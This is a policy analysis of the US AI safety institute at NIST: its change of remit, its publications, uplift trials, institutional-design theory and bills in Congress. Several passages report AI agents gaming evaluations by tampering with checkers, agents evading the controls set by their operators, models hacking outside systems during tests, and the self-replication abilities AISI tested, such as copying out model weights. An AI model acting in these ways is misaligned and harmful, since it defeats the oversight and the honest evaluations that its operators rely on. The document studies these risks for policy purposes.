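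The change of remit was openly political. When Lutnick renamed the institute, he complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". Three months earlier, Wired had reported that NIST had dropped mentions of AI safety and fairness from its instructions to members of the research consortium and had asked them to reduce "ideological bias". According to slides that NIST (2026) prepared for its outside advisers, the institute's five focus areas by March 2026 were domestic adoption of AI, adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection of American AI from adversaries.

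Britain had made a similar change in February 2025. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The two governments moved their institutes towards security within four months of each other, although only one institute was in a measurement agency.

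### The American publications, by subject

The table counts 22 items, each once by its main subject, and includes agreements and requests for comment as well as papers. Nineteen come from NIST's list of news about the institute, which had 21 items at the start of December 2026, going back to November 2024. The count leaves out a meeting announcement and a note on the 2025 renaming. It adds three documents missing from the list: the first draft of the misuse guidelines (July 2024), a draft guide to benchmarks, and a post on AI agents that cheat in evaluations. The last column gives examples of British work, since AISI publishes too much for a comparable short count.

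| Main subject | US items to 20 January 2025 | US items since then | Examples from AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 3 | 0 | Tests of cyber and biological capabilities |
| Loss of control | 0 | 1 | Self-replication benchmark; study of sabotage |
| Security of AI systems | 1 | 2 | Tests of models' safeguards |
| Evaluation method | 0 | 8 | Studies of cheating and of computing limits |
| Foreign models | 0 | 5 | Joint assessment of Kimi K3 |
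| Adoption | 0 | 2 | Not a main task |

Thirteen of the 22 American items are about evaluation method or foreign models, and only one is mainly about loss of control. Some of these classifications are debatable. The post on cheating could count as work on loss of control, which would make two, and the November 2026 draft on uplift could go under misuse. The zero for misuse since January 2025 makes the change look larger than it is, because the institute tests foreign models for their ability to carry out cyberattacks.

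The one item on loss of control appeared under Trump. Biden's institute published no document mainly on the subject, although its joint tests with AISI measured how well models could do AI research, which is relevant to concerns about systems improving themselves. Publications on loss of control were therefore already scarce before the change of president. That could reflect the host agency's influence, but one would also expect it from a new institute with about a dozen staff.

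The two adoption items have a different purpose from the rest. One is the agreement to support federal purchasing, and the other is NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, which describes an effort to help agents become "widely adopted with confidence" and work smoothly with one another. One of the initiative's three strands is research on agent security, so it may also reduce some risks.

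### What a count of publications misses

Counting publications gives a blog post the same weight as an evaluation that took months. More seriously, it leaves out most of the institute's more than 40 assessments, which were unpublished even before the reported pause of June 2026.

Much of the unpublished work goes to other agencies. The institute chairs the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, whose members in March 2026 included the NSA, the National Institutes of Health and the departments of Energy, Homeland Security and War. NIST told its advisers that the taskforce would distribute its findings to "key partners" in the national security community. The institute's agreements with developers also provide for confidential sharing of results, and waive the usual terms of service so that evaluators may try to break a model's safeguards.

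Partners publish some of the work themselves. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark to help government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that it was the first benchmark from the company's partnership with the institute. The table omits DualChem because Scale published it.

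These omissions probably make the count understate the institute's work on loss of control. Test methods are harmless to publish, and reports on Chinese models suit the administration. Evidence that an unreleased American model had evaded its operators would be commercially sensitive and might be classified. The count is therefore decent evidence of what the public can learn from the institute, but much weaker evidence of what its staff study. Still, the institute's description of its national security evaluations in March mentions only cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, so there is no sign of a large hidden programme on loss of control.

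### Misuse and the measurement of uplift

The institute's main work on misuse is its draft guide for developers of powerful general-purpose models. It advises them to anticipate how people might misuse a model, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, and deal with it before release. The second draft, from January 2025, added more detail on cyber, chemical and biological dangers. NIST lists no final version. The guide covers deliberate misuse, not harm that an AI system causes without anyone intending it.

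To judge misuse, an evaluator needs to know how much uplift a model gives an attacker who already has a search engine and a library. If a share *p*₁ of people complete a task with the AI system and a share *p*₀ complete it without the system, the uplift is the difference *p*₁ − *p*₀, or it can be written as the ratio *p*₁/*p*₀. Some organisations use the word for any improvement in human performance, while others use it only for help with serious harm.

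Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe uplift studies as randomised controlled trials, or similar studies, of how access to AI affects human performance. Researchers recruit people who resemble a possible attacker, such as novices with no laboratory training, and assign them at random to two groups. One group may use the AI system and the internet, and the other only the internet. Both groups get the same tasks and the same amount of time. Graders who do not know which group a person was in mark the results. Because the groups were assigned at random, a large difference between them is probably due to the AI system. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so the tasks are harmless substitutes that need similar skills.

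In the summer of 2025 the research organisation Active Site ran such a trial with 153 novices. The tasks together resembled a viral rescue, the recovery of infectious virus from genetic material. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Because so few people succeeded, the rough 95 per cent confidence interval for AI's effect is wide, from 9 percentage points below zero to 6 above, and the trial could not rule out that AI had nearly doubled the success rate.

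The result also aged quickly. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given bad advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong assembly method. This advice was evidently part of the reason novices failed, though many people had assumed the reason was a lack of hands-on skill. A 2026 model recommended the right fragments and method. Better advice does not guarantee better laboratory work, but a government that had relied on the 2025 result would have had reason to repeat the trial within about a year.

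Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies and found that this problem was common. AI systems change during a trial, the control group's tools also improve, and some participants are much better than others at using AI. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests asking what researchers measured in any safety evaluation and which claims that supports. The Active Site trial measured novices using mid-2025 models, so it supports a cautious claim about such novices and hardly any claim about a trained virologist.

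In its draft of 24 November 2026, NIST took on a difficult measurement problem that bears directly on mass harm. This is evidence against the idea that a measurement agency avoids catastrophic risks altogether. But an uplift study needs a human user for the AI to help, so it has no obvious use for assessing what an AI system might do without, or against, instructions.

### Cheating agents and control incidents

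An AI agent cheats in an evaluation when it gets credit for a task without doing it as intended, for example by finding the answer online or tampering with the program that checks it. NIST's post on cheating describes evaluations as tools for comparing models. Cheating matters for that purpose because it produces false scores. A researcher worried about loss of control would see the same behaviour as a small example of a system pursuing a goal its operators did not intend, so NIST's measurement work can produce evidence about control even when that is not its purpose.

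The institute came much closer to the subject in October 2026 with NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the guide to incidents during training and testing. The guide defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the rules or security measures meant to limit its task or ensure human oversight. An agent that follows an attacker's hidden instructions does not meet the definition, because someone told it what to do. A control incident could involve unauthorised payments or the movement of physical machinery rather than hacking.

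In voluntary guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to give agents as little access as possible, to route any network traffic through a monitored gateway, and to be able to shut an agent down quickly. Developers should look especially for ways an agent could copy the model's weights or run the model unmonitored. They should also expect agents to find and exploit security weaknesses often. After an incident, they should notify the government and share information with the public.

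The guide cites NIST's Cybersecurity Framework throughout, down to individual controls. NIST in effect treats loss of control as a kind of security incident, which it already knew how to handle. This is a sensible way to contain today's agents, but none of the guide's ten practices addresses the deeper problem of how to train an AI system that would not try to get around its limits.

Politics and events both helped shape the guide. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) traces NIST's incident work to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for the government to prepare for AI system failures. More than 400 people attended a workshop on the subject in May 2026. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the resulting report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

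Then, over the summer, disclosures showed that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked other organisations' systems during testing. Taylor (2026), who had set up CAISI at NIST and now runs an AI company, cited these disclosures in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* to argue that AI systems need consistent checks against public safety benchmarks. By October, loss of control was plainly a demonstrable risk, at least in a mild form. The work behind the institute's guide had begun before the danger became visible, but a sceptic could reasonably complain that the institute wrote the guide itself only afterwards.

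### Extreme risks in the AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, before the institute existed, so the framework better reflects the agency's own habits. It is a voluntary guide for any organisation that builds or uses AI, with advice under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. It treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be.

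NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is firmer on extreme risks than its reputation suggests. Where "catastrophic risks are present", it advises organisations to stop development and deployment safely until they have managed the risks sufficiently. It also says that a risk they cannot measure is not necessarily low, and advises them to record such risks. But it gives no threshold for a catastrophic risk and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate, so a developer who doubts that any catastrophe is possible can follow the framework without stopping development or deployment.

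NIST was more restrictive in July 2024, when it published a generative AI companion to the framework. The companion lists twelve risks, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It covers only risks that already had some empirical evidence and explicitly excludes "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems, which would include loss of control to such a system. This is the best documentary evidence that NIST's approach favours dangers it can already observe, and it dates from the Biden administration, so Trump's priorities cannot explain it.

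In its Action Plan, the Trump administration told NIST to revise the framework by removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, none of which concerns catastrophic risk. NIST still listed the revision as future work in March 2026.

### Why measurement might favour familiar risks

According to one argument, a measurement culture leads an agency to neglect the worst risks even if its staff act in good faith. A measurement agency earns its reputation with results that other laboratories can repeat, so its evaluators need tasks they can set many times, with outcomes they can check. Hacking challenges and chemistry questions meet these requirements. But nobody can stage a global loss of control, and there is no agreed sign that one is about to begin. If managers reward repeatable results, staff and money will gradually move towards the dangers that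 can be tested repeatedly.

NIST's guidance lends this some support. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft on one type of test, in which a program sets the tasks and marks the answers. Smith (2026) explained in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that such benchmarks suit tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable. This advice is sound, and NIST did not claim that benchmarks suit every risk. A problem arises if an institute mostly does the kind of testing its guidance covers best.

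Rare failures are also hard to rule out by testing. If an agent has a probability *p* of doing something dangerous in each test run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives a *p* of roughly 3/*n*. An evaluator who sees no failures in 300 runs can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure. Even that result would be reassuring only if the tests resembled real use and the model did not behave better because it recognised a test.

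Better statistics can solve only part of this. Executive Gov summarised a NIST publication that distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its likely accuracy on a wider population of similar questions. To estimate the wider accuracy, NIST recommends a generalised linear mixed model, which treats the test questions as a sample and accounts for how much they differ in difficulty. This works reasonably well for competition mathematics, because evaluators know what other competition questions look like, but no one can describe the full population of situations in which an AI system might escape human control.

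NIST's evaluators are aware of such problems. In a public list of open questions about measurement, NIST asked how to ensure that a test measures the concept it is meant to measure, and how to distinguish a model's worst-case performance from its average. The second question is central to catastrophic risk, where one very bad outcome can matter more than thousands of good ones.

NIST has also long worked on rare disasters. It leads the federal earthquake programme and investigates building collapses. Engineers cannot produce an earthquake on demand, so they test steel, joints and model structures and combine the results. AISI took a similar approach in its 2025 self-replication benchmark. It divided the danger into four abilities: obtaining money and computing power, copying out a model's weights, installing the copy on another computer, and keeping it running. It wrote 86 tasks to test them.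 Evaluators can therefore run repeatable tests on parts of a novel risk, although passing every test does not prove that a system would combine these abilities in the real world.

The argument is therefore right about what is easy to measure, but it applies to anyone who runs tests, whether in a ministry or a standards agency. A critic who blames the host agency needs evidence that people at NIST resisted work on extreme risks.

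### The dispute over Paul Christiano

The nearest thing to such evidence is a press report. In March 2024, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* said that staff and scientists at NIST had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to the new institute. Christiano had helped develop the training of language models on human feedback, and then founded a research group on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent.

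The reported objection was to his ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and effort and has funded much of the work on catastrophic AI risk. Staff reportedly feared that these ties would compromise the institute's objectivity. The movement already provoked strong feelings. VentureBeat's *Biden appoints AI Safety Institute leaders as NIST funding concerns linger* had described RAND, NIST's intended research partner, as tied to it.

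VentureBeat's report, if accurate, fits the idea of a clash between measurement scientists and people who think about unprecedented disasters. But it relied on "at least two sources", both anonymous, and said they had direct knowledge without saying whether they worked at NIST. A scientist could also object to a candidate's ties to a movement and still think loss of control is a serious risk that should be studied.

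Commerce Secretary Raimondo appointed Christiano anyway, naming him head of AI safety on 16 April 2024 as one of five new members of the leadership team, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute* (2024). Whatever NIST's staff thought, they did not keep a leading researcher on catastrophic risk out of the institute. The commerce secretary made that decision, and Lutnick, as commerce secretary, also made the decision to change the institute's remit a year later.

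### Host, budget and politics as causes

A security remit does not explain the American gap, because AISI also took one on in 2025 and kept working on loss of control. It published the self-replication benchmark two months after changing its name. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £15 million from several governments, companies and charities. It has since studied whether models would sabotage safety research.

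The host agency remains a possible cause, since AISI has never been in a measurement agency. The strongest evidence for this explanation is NIST's decision in July 2024 to leave out speculative risks. But NIST also housed an institute whose head of AI safety was Christiano and whose tasks included system autonomy. In 2026 it put its name to a guide on agents that act against their operators' rules, which it would have been unlikely to do if its culture prevented it from taking an interest in the subject.

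Budget probably matters more. The Alignment Project alone is worth about $20 million, twice what Congress gives the American institute in a year. An institute of about 30 people that has to test American and Chinese models, write guidance and advise buyers has little time for research with uncertain results. But a small budget only explains why the institute does less of everything, not why five publications were about Chinese models and one was about loss of control.

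Politics explains that choice best, and the evidence is unusually direct. The evaluations of Chinese models and the October guide both followed requests in the Action Plan. In its March slides, NIST listed the institute's main activities beside the Action Plan items they were meant to fulfil. The plan named NIST in more than 25 actions, so the administration did not leave NIST to choose its work on scientific interest alone.

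The causes can also reinforce one another. A measurement agency may readily accept an order to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", because its staff do that work best. The White House's new task force now lists "model control and accountability" among its subjects, which will further test whether NIST limits the institute's work. If the institute publishes much more about loss of control in 2027 while still part of NIST, the host will look like a minor obstacle. The case against the host will be stronger if the institute gets the instruction and the money to study loss of control but still publishes mostly benchmarks.

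## Institutional-design arguments and proposals to move the US institute

Scholars of American government have studied what happens when one agency has several jobs and what protects an agency from outside pressure. Their theories, which long predate frontier model testing, offer reasons both for leaving the institute in NIST and for moving it.

### Agencies with conflicting goals

In *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), the law professor Eric Biber argued that an agency with several goals will tend to neglect one that is hard to measure if it conflicts with one that is easy to measure. Many of his examples were land and environmental agencies such as the Forest Service, which has to sell timber and also protect wildlife. Congress can count the timber sold each year, but the effect on wildlife may take decades to show.

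The reasoning resembles an economic model that Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published in 1991. In the model, an employee divides a working week between two tasks, and the employer can measure the results of only one. If the employer pays a bonus for the measurable task, the employee will move hours to it from the other. The unmeasured task suffers even if the employer cares about it more. The employer may do better to pay a flat wage or to give the two tasks to different people. In government, budgets and political praise create much the same incentive as the bonus.

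The Commerce Department's main job is to promote economic growth. According to Transformer, this is one reason some members of the House Science Committee have discussed moving the institute to another department. Officials can count exports and new products but not the disasters that a test prevented, so if Biber is right, a commerce secretary will usually give more attention to exports.

Biber recognised that splitting an agency does not remove the conflict. If one agency promotes AI and another tests it, the president or Congress still has to choose between them when they disagree, and the smaller agency may lose. He also considered a milder remedy, in which a second agency comments on or limits the first's decisions. For example, the Fish and Wildlife Service reviews other agencies' projects that might harm endangered species.

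The conflict is also weaker inside NIST than it was in the Forest Service, which could not both cut down a tree and preserve it. NIST can measure a model's dangers accurately and still help its developer sell it. The theory is therefore a better argument against housing the institute in the Commerce Department than against housing it in NIST, and moving it to another Commerce office would not resolve the objection.

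### Protection beyond limits on dismissal

Lawyers often call an agency independent if the president can dismiss its head only for a specified reason, such as neglect of duty. In *Insulating Agencies* (2010), the law professor Rachel Barkow argued that this test is too narrow, because an industry can gain control of an agency even when its head has this protection. She drew attention to where an agency gets its money, what jobs its officials may take after they leave, how much power other agencies have over its work, and whether it can collect and publish information that wins public support.

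The law limits the president's power to dismiss members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, for example, but the commission depends on Congress for its annual budget. It must also usually give a manufacturer a chance to comment before publishing information about a named product.

The US institute has almost none of the protections on Barkow's list. Congress could add most of them without moving the institute out of NIST, for example by requiring it to publish its evaluations or by funding it for several years at a time.

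Each protection also has a drawback. A ban on working for AI companies after leaving government would deter the researchers the institute most needs to hire. Fees from developers would free it from annual appropriations but make it dependent on the companies it tests. The better protected an agency is, the harder it is for elected politicians to correct its mistakes.

### Reputation as a source of power

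The political scientist Daniel Carpenter's work on other agencies offers the strongest theoretical case for a host like NIST. In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) and *Reputation and Power* (2010), he argued that an agency gains freedom when several different groups believe it can do something no other body can, because overruling it then becomes politically damaging.

Carpenter's main example in the later book was the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States, and an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve it without better evidence of safety. The drug turned out to have caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. Kelsey became a national hero, and in 1962 Congress gave the FDA more power over new drugs.

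The 1953 AD-X2 affair fits the theory too, since scientists' respect for the National Bureau of Standards helped its director keep his job. But Kelsey could delay thalidomide only because a 1938 law required companies to apply to the FDA before selling a new drug. The FDA's reputation enlarged a legal power it already had, and NIST has no such power over AI models.

An agency also needs to show people what it can do. NIST's standing among chemists and engineers does not automatically extend to an office of about 30 people that opened in 2023. The institute would probably gain more credibility from being the first to find a serious flaw, and getting public credit for it, than from NIST's long history. Restrictions on publication are therefore more harmful than they look, because they prevent the institute from earning its own reputation.

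### Whether testers should also enforce

Aviation supports the argument that people are more candid with a body that cannot punish them. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report errors and near misses, but many did not trust the agency that could take away their licences. NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. It removes names before sharing the information and still receives tens of thousands of reports a year. Like NIST, NASA has technical skill and no power to punish the people it hears from.

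Separating testing from regulation also protects the quality of the findings. An official who has approved a product may not want to discover that it is dangerous, and one who hopes to impose a fine may look too hard for faults.

The main danger is that the enforcer will ignore the tester. In June 1972 the cargo door of a DC-10 airliner came off in flight near Windsor, Ontario, and the crew barely landed the plane. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, recommended changes to the door. The FAA could have ordered them but let the manufacturer make improvements voluntarily. In March 1974 a cargo door failed on another DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

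A combined agency avoids that handover. At the FDA, the scientists who assess a drug work for the body that can refuse to approve it, and the EU's AI Office similarly combines testing and enforcement. A combined agency can still act too late, but it can't blame the delay on not being told about the danger.

Testing and enforcement can be done by different agencies if the law gives the tester access and requires the enforcer to respond. Congress had a chance to try both requirements in 1974, when it reorganised nuclear regulation and accident investigation.

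### The split of the Atomic Energy Commission

From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote civilian nuclear power and regulate its safety. By the early 1970s critics accused the commission of playing down doubts, including those of its own researchers, about whether emergency systems would cool an overheating reactor. The Energy Reorganization Act of October 1974 abolished the commission and gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and research, promotion and weapons to an agency that became part of the Energy Department in 1977.

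The NRC started work in January 1975 with a single mission and five members on fixed terms. But it inherited the old commission's regulatory staff, rules and relationship with the industry. After the Three Mile Island reactor accident of March 1979, a presidential inquiry led by John Kemeny found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived at the NRC, and that the agency was too preoccupied with licensing plants to give safety enough attention. Many of the biggest improvements, such as better training for reactor operators, came after the accident.

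The split therefore removed the formal conflict of goals but did not quickly change how people worked. It may also have created the opposite problem, as many people in the industry and in Congress came to think that the NRC was too cautious because it takes the blame for an accident but gets little credit for a plant that opens. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy.

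This history is a poor precedent for moving the AI institute, though advocates of the move sometimes have it in mind. In 1974 Congress was dividing existing powers, whereas NIST has no regulatory power over AI developers to separate out.

### The removal of the NTSB from the Transportation Department

The NTSB is a closer parallel because it establishes facts and does not regulate. When it opened in 1967, it was part of the new Transportation Department. It reached its own conclusions about accidents but relied on the department for administrative support. Its investigators often had to decide whether the FAA, which was in the same department, had contributed to a crash.

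Congress moved the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation with an act that took effect in April 1975. The act said that an investigating agency had to be "totally separate and independent" of any other. The NTSB began sending its budget requests to Congress at the same time as to the president, which made it harder for the White House to cut them quietly. The transportation secretary also had to reply in writing to each NTSB recommendation within 90 days.

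The recommendations have remained voluntary, but regulators and companies have accepted most of them. When the department rejects a warning, the duty to reply requires an official to explain why in public. Congress could create the same duty for the AI institute's findings without moving the institute out of NIST.

The NTSB has been effective partly because it is independent and partly because it can subpoena records and examine wreckage, much as NIST can after a building collapse. An independent AI institute without a legal right to test models would still depend on developers for access.

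Legal limits on dismissal have recently given members of the NRC and NTSB little protection, as at the Federal Trade Commission. In 2025 Trump dismissed NRC member Christopher Hanson and NTSB vice-chair Alvin Brown before their terms ended.

### The AI Security and Innovation Act

The proposal that is furthest along, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would keep the institute in NIST and write it into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill in June 2026. The House Science Committee approved it by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June, according to the committee's Republicans.

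The bill's text before the committee amended it authorises $20 million a year, twice what Congress appropriated for 2026. The centre would make voluntary testing agreements with developers and evaluate both American models and those of foreign adversaries. It could hire up to 15 technical experts at salaries as high as the vice-president's. But the bill denies the director any power to regulate or enforce, and the section would expire after five years.

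Transformer described the bill as calling for a study of moving the centre out of NIST. Under the original text, the commerce secretary "may" carry out the study but is not required to. The study would cover moving the centre to another Commerce agency or making it a separate agency within the department, and could recommend extra powers and money. The options do not include the Energy Department or any other host outside Commerce.

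One clause addresses the problem that Carpenter's and Barkow's theories would predict. It would give the director the right to take part in any interagency White House process on AI policy and to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. If the White House did tell the institute to stay away from such meetings in 2026, this clause would have made that instruction unlawful.

The bill does less to ensure publication. The director could publish evaluations but would not have to. Information from a developer could not become public without the developer's consent, which might let a company block much of a report on its model. The director would also have no fixed term and no protection from dismissal.

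Another clause would bar federal, state and local governments from using information a developer shares with the centre to regulate the related activity. As with NASA's reports from pilots, this would give companies a strong reason to be candid. But if one of the centre's tests revealed a serious danger, officials might be unable to use that finding to restrict the model.

Some of these details may have changed. House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills* records that the committee adopted a substitute text from Obernolte and at least two further amendments.

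The main disagreement was over money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that Obernolte called his own bill's $20 million "insufficient" and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more than $20 million. Transformer attributed the lower figure to a House rule that limits how much new spending such a bill can authorise.

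### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

Three weeks before the committee vote, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much broader draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office describes CAISI as a Commerce Department body with a director appointed by the secretary. Transformer reported that this would take CAISI out of NIST. CAISI would receive $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, plus fees from auditors and large developers.

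The draft would also change CAISI's job by having it license private "independent verification organizations" to audit developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The auditors would check whether a developer was following its own safety framework and whether the framework was good enough. Developers would have to report serious safety incidents to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was at imminent risk of death or serious injury.

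CAISI would thus have power over the auditors but little direct power over developers. Federal and state attorneys general would take developers to court, where fines could reach $1 million a day. Transformer noted that the draft would not force a developer to follow its auditor's advice.

This design separates the tester from the enforcer, but it gives CAISI a new conflict of interest. CAISI would license auditors and still evaluate models itself, so it could discover that an auditor it had licensed missed something. It may be reluctant to announce the mistake, because that would expose a failure of its own licensing system.

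Obernolte and Trahan never formally introduced the draft. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported immediate opposition from AI safety groups. The sponsors then tried to pass parts of the draft separately. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft borrowed from an older bipartisan bill, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, which would also write CAISI into law under a director chosen by the commerce secretary. All these versions leave the institute in the Commerce Department.

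### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 23 July 2026. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described it as drawn from the earlier draft. The bill does not mention CAISI. It would give most of the work planned for CAISI to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the rules for developers' safety frameworks and license the auditors.

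The bill would also fill the legal gap that the Fable episode exposed. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The definition of catastrophic risk covers certain incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, including incidents in which a model evades human control.

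The secretary would begin with a provisional order, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the order would last at most 45 days. To issue a final order, the secretary would have to set out the factual basis in writing. The final order would last 90 days and be renewable, and the developer could challenge it in a federal court in Washington. Fines for disobeying an order could reach $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully disobeyed one could go to prison for up to ten years.

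Technical testing plays a small part in this process. If the secretary had published relevant test methods, a final order would have to include an assessment that applied them. A provisional order would not need a technical assessment. NIST could develop the test methods and CAISI could apply them, but the bill does not require the secretary to ask either.

These orders would be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An export-control letter like the one about Fable would be unenforceable if it were based on that risk. Officials could still argue that a letter was about foreign access, so the bill would narrow the powers improvised in June 2026 but might not end their use.

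King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, called the bill the most promising proposal so far for governing frontier AI risks. He liked licensed auditors because they can change their methods as models improve, whereas Congress would have to amend a technical standard written into law. This is a good way to handle fast-moving technology, but it depends heavily on the quality of the auditors, who would have to recruit from the same small pool of experts as the institute.

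The new office looks weak. A LessWrong forum post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, notes that the bill creates the under secretary in one line of its definitions. The bill authorises no budget or special hiring, and gives the official 180 days to produce several sets of rules. The president appoints other under secretaries of commerce with the Senate's approval, but the secretary alone would choose this one. The post's author doubted that a new office would work better than CAISI, which at least has evaluators.

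Obernolte's two bills could also conflict. If both became law in their early form, developers could argue that the secretary may not base an emergency order on information they had shared with the NIST centre. Unless Congress added an exception, the government might be unable to use its best technical evidence.

### Where the bills stand

Neither bill appears to have had a vote since August 2026. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted a committee to consider the FRONTIER Act in September and add rules on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). On 1 September Trahan urged the House Energy and Commerce Committee to take up the bill. She described existing federal oversight as "ad hoc, opaque and blunt" (Whitford, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*, 2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the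 bill as pending in that committee.

Later that month, CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some House Democrats wanted the Speaker to delay a recess until members passed AI safeguards. In November, 26 House members formed a caucus on AI safety. Smalley's *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (2026) described it as notable that seven were Republicans, given that the White House opposed regulating AI.

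Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse. The committee's unanimous vote suggests that a law to keep the institute in NIST has a fair chance in the next Congress. Support for emergency powers is much less certain, since no committee has voted on them.

### Energy, the NSA, the White House or a new department

Among possible hosts outside Commerce, the Energy Department has the best practical case. Transformer reported that members of the Science Committee had privately discussed it as a host because of its national security resources and its supercomputing agreement with AI companies. They also mentioned the departments of War and State, for their knowledge of military use and diplomacy. Transformer did not expect the institute to leave NIST soon.

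Moving the institute to the Department of Energy would not solve Biber's problem. The department promotes AI for scientific research through its Genesis Mission, which began in November 2025 and has leading developers as partners. It is also the successor to the promotional half of the Atomic Energy Commission, which would make it an odd choice for anyone who wants to separate safety from promotion. The War Department has a different conflict, because it buys AI and might be slow to publicise a weakness in a system it uses.

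In October 2026, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, suggested sharing the institute's work instead of moving it. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, they asked the administration to give CAISSI enough money and expertise within NIST. They also wanted the Energy Department's laboratories to be able to test models for serious national security risks, and qualified private testers to add capacity.

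The NSA already sets the threshold for the voluntary reviews under Trump's June order, but no known bill would move the institute there. An NSA host would suit classified cyber tests better than biological tests. The institute would also find it almost impossible to build the public reputation that Carpenter considered so valuable.

The informal reporting line to the White House could become a full transfer, which would leave the evaluators with hardly any of the protections Barkow described.

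Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a more radical plan, which would ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A department would have a seat in the cabinet and more influence than an office in NIST. But it would not be independent, because the president could dismiss its secretary at will.

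OpenAI's June 2026 plan for a stronger CAISI would also turn the main state laws on frontier AI into federal law and then override state laws, according to a summary by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). A stronger national tester could be valuable, but OpenAI would also gain a single set of rules and fewer regulators, so its support is not independent evidence that this is the best design.

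### Five hosts compared

The table gives rough scores from 0 (very weak) to 3 (strong). To isolate the effect of the host, the scores assume that Congress gives the institute no new power over developers. Congress would have to pass a founding law to create an independent agency, so for that option alone, the scores also assume a law that requires publication and limits dismissals.

| Host | Access to models | Classified work | Publication | Protection from dismissal | Enforcement |
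|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in NIST | 2: agreements with leading US developers, all voluntary | 1: can join classified tests but needs other agencies' secret knowledge | 2: publishes dated assessments, but politicians have interfered | 0: the commerce secretary can replace the institute's director | 1: no power itself, but export controls are in the same department |
| Separate Commerce office | 2: could probably take over the existing agreements | 1: would start with the same staff and partners | 1: no scientific publishing tradition to rely on | 0: under the same secretary | 1: equally close to export controls |
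| Energy Department | 2: already works with developers on computing | 3: has weapons laboratories and cleared staff | 1: publishes open science but keeps weapons work secret | 1: contractors employ most laboratory staff | 0: no authority over AI releases |
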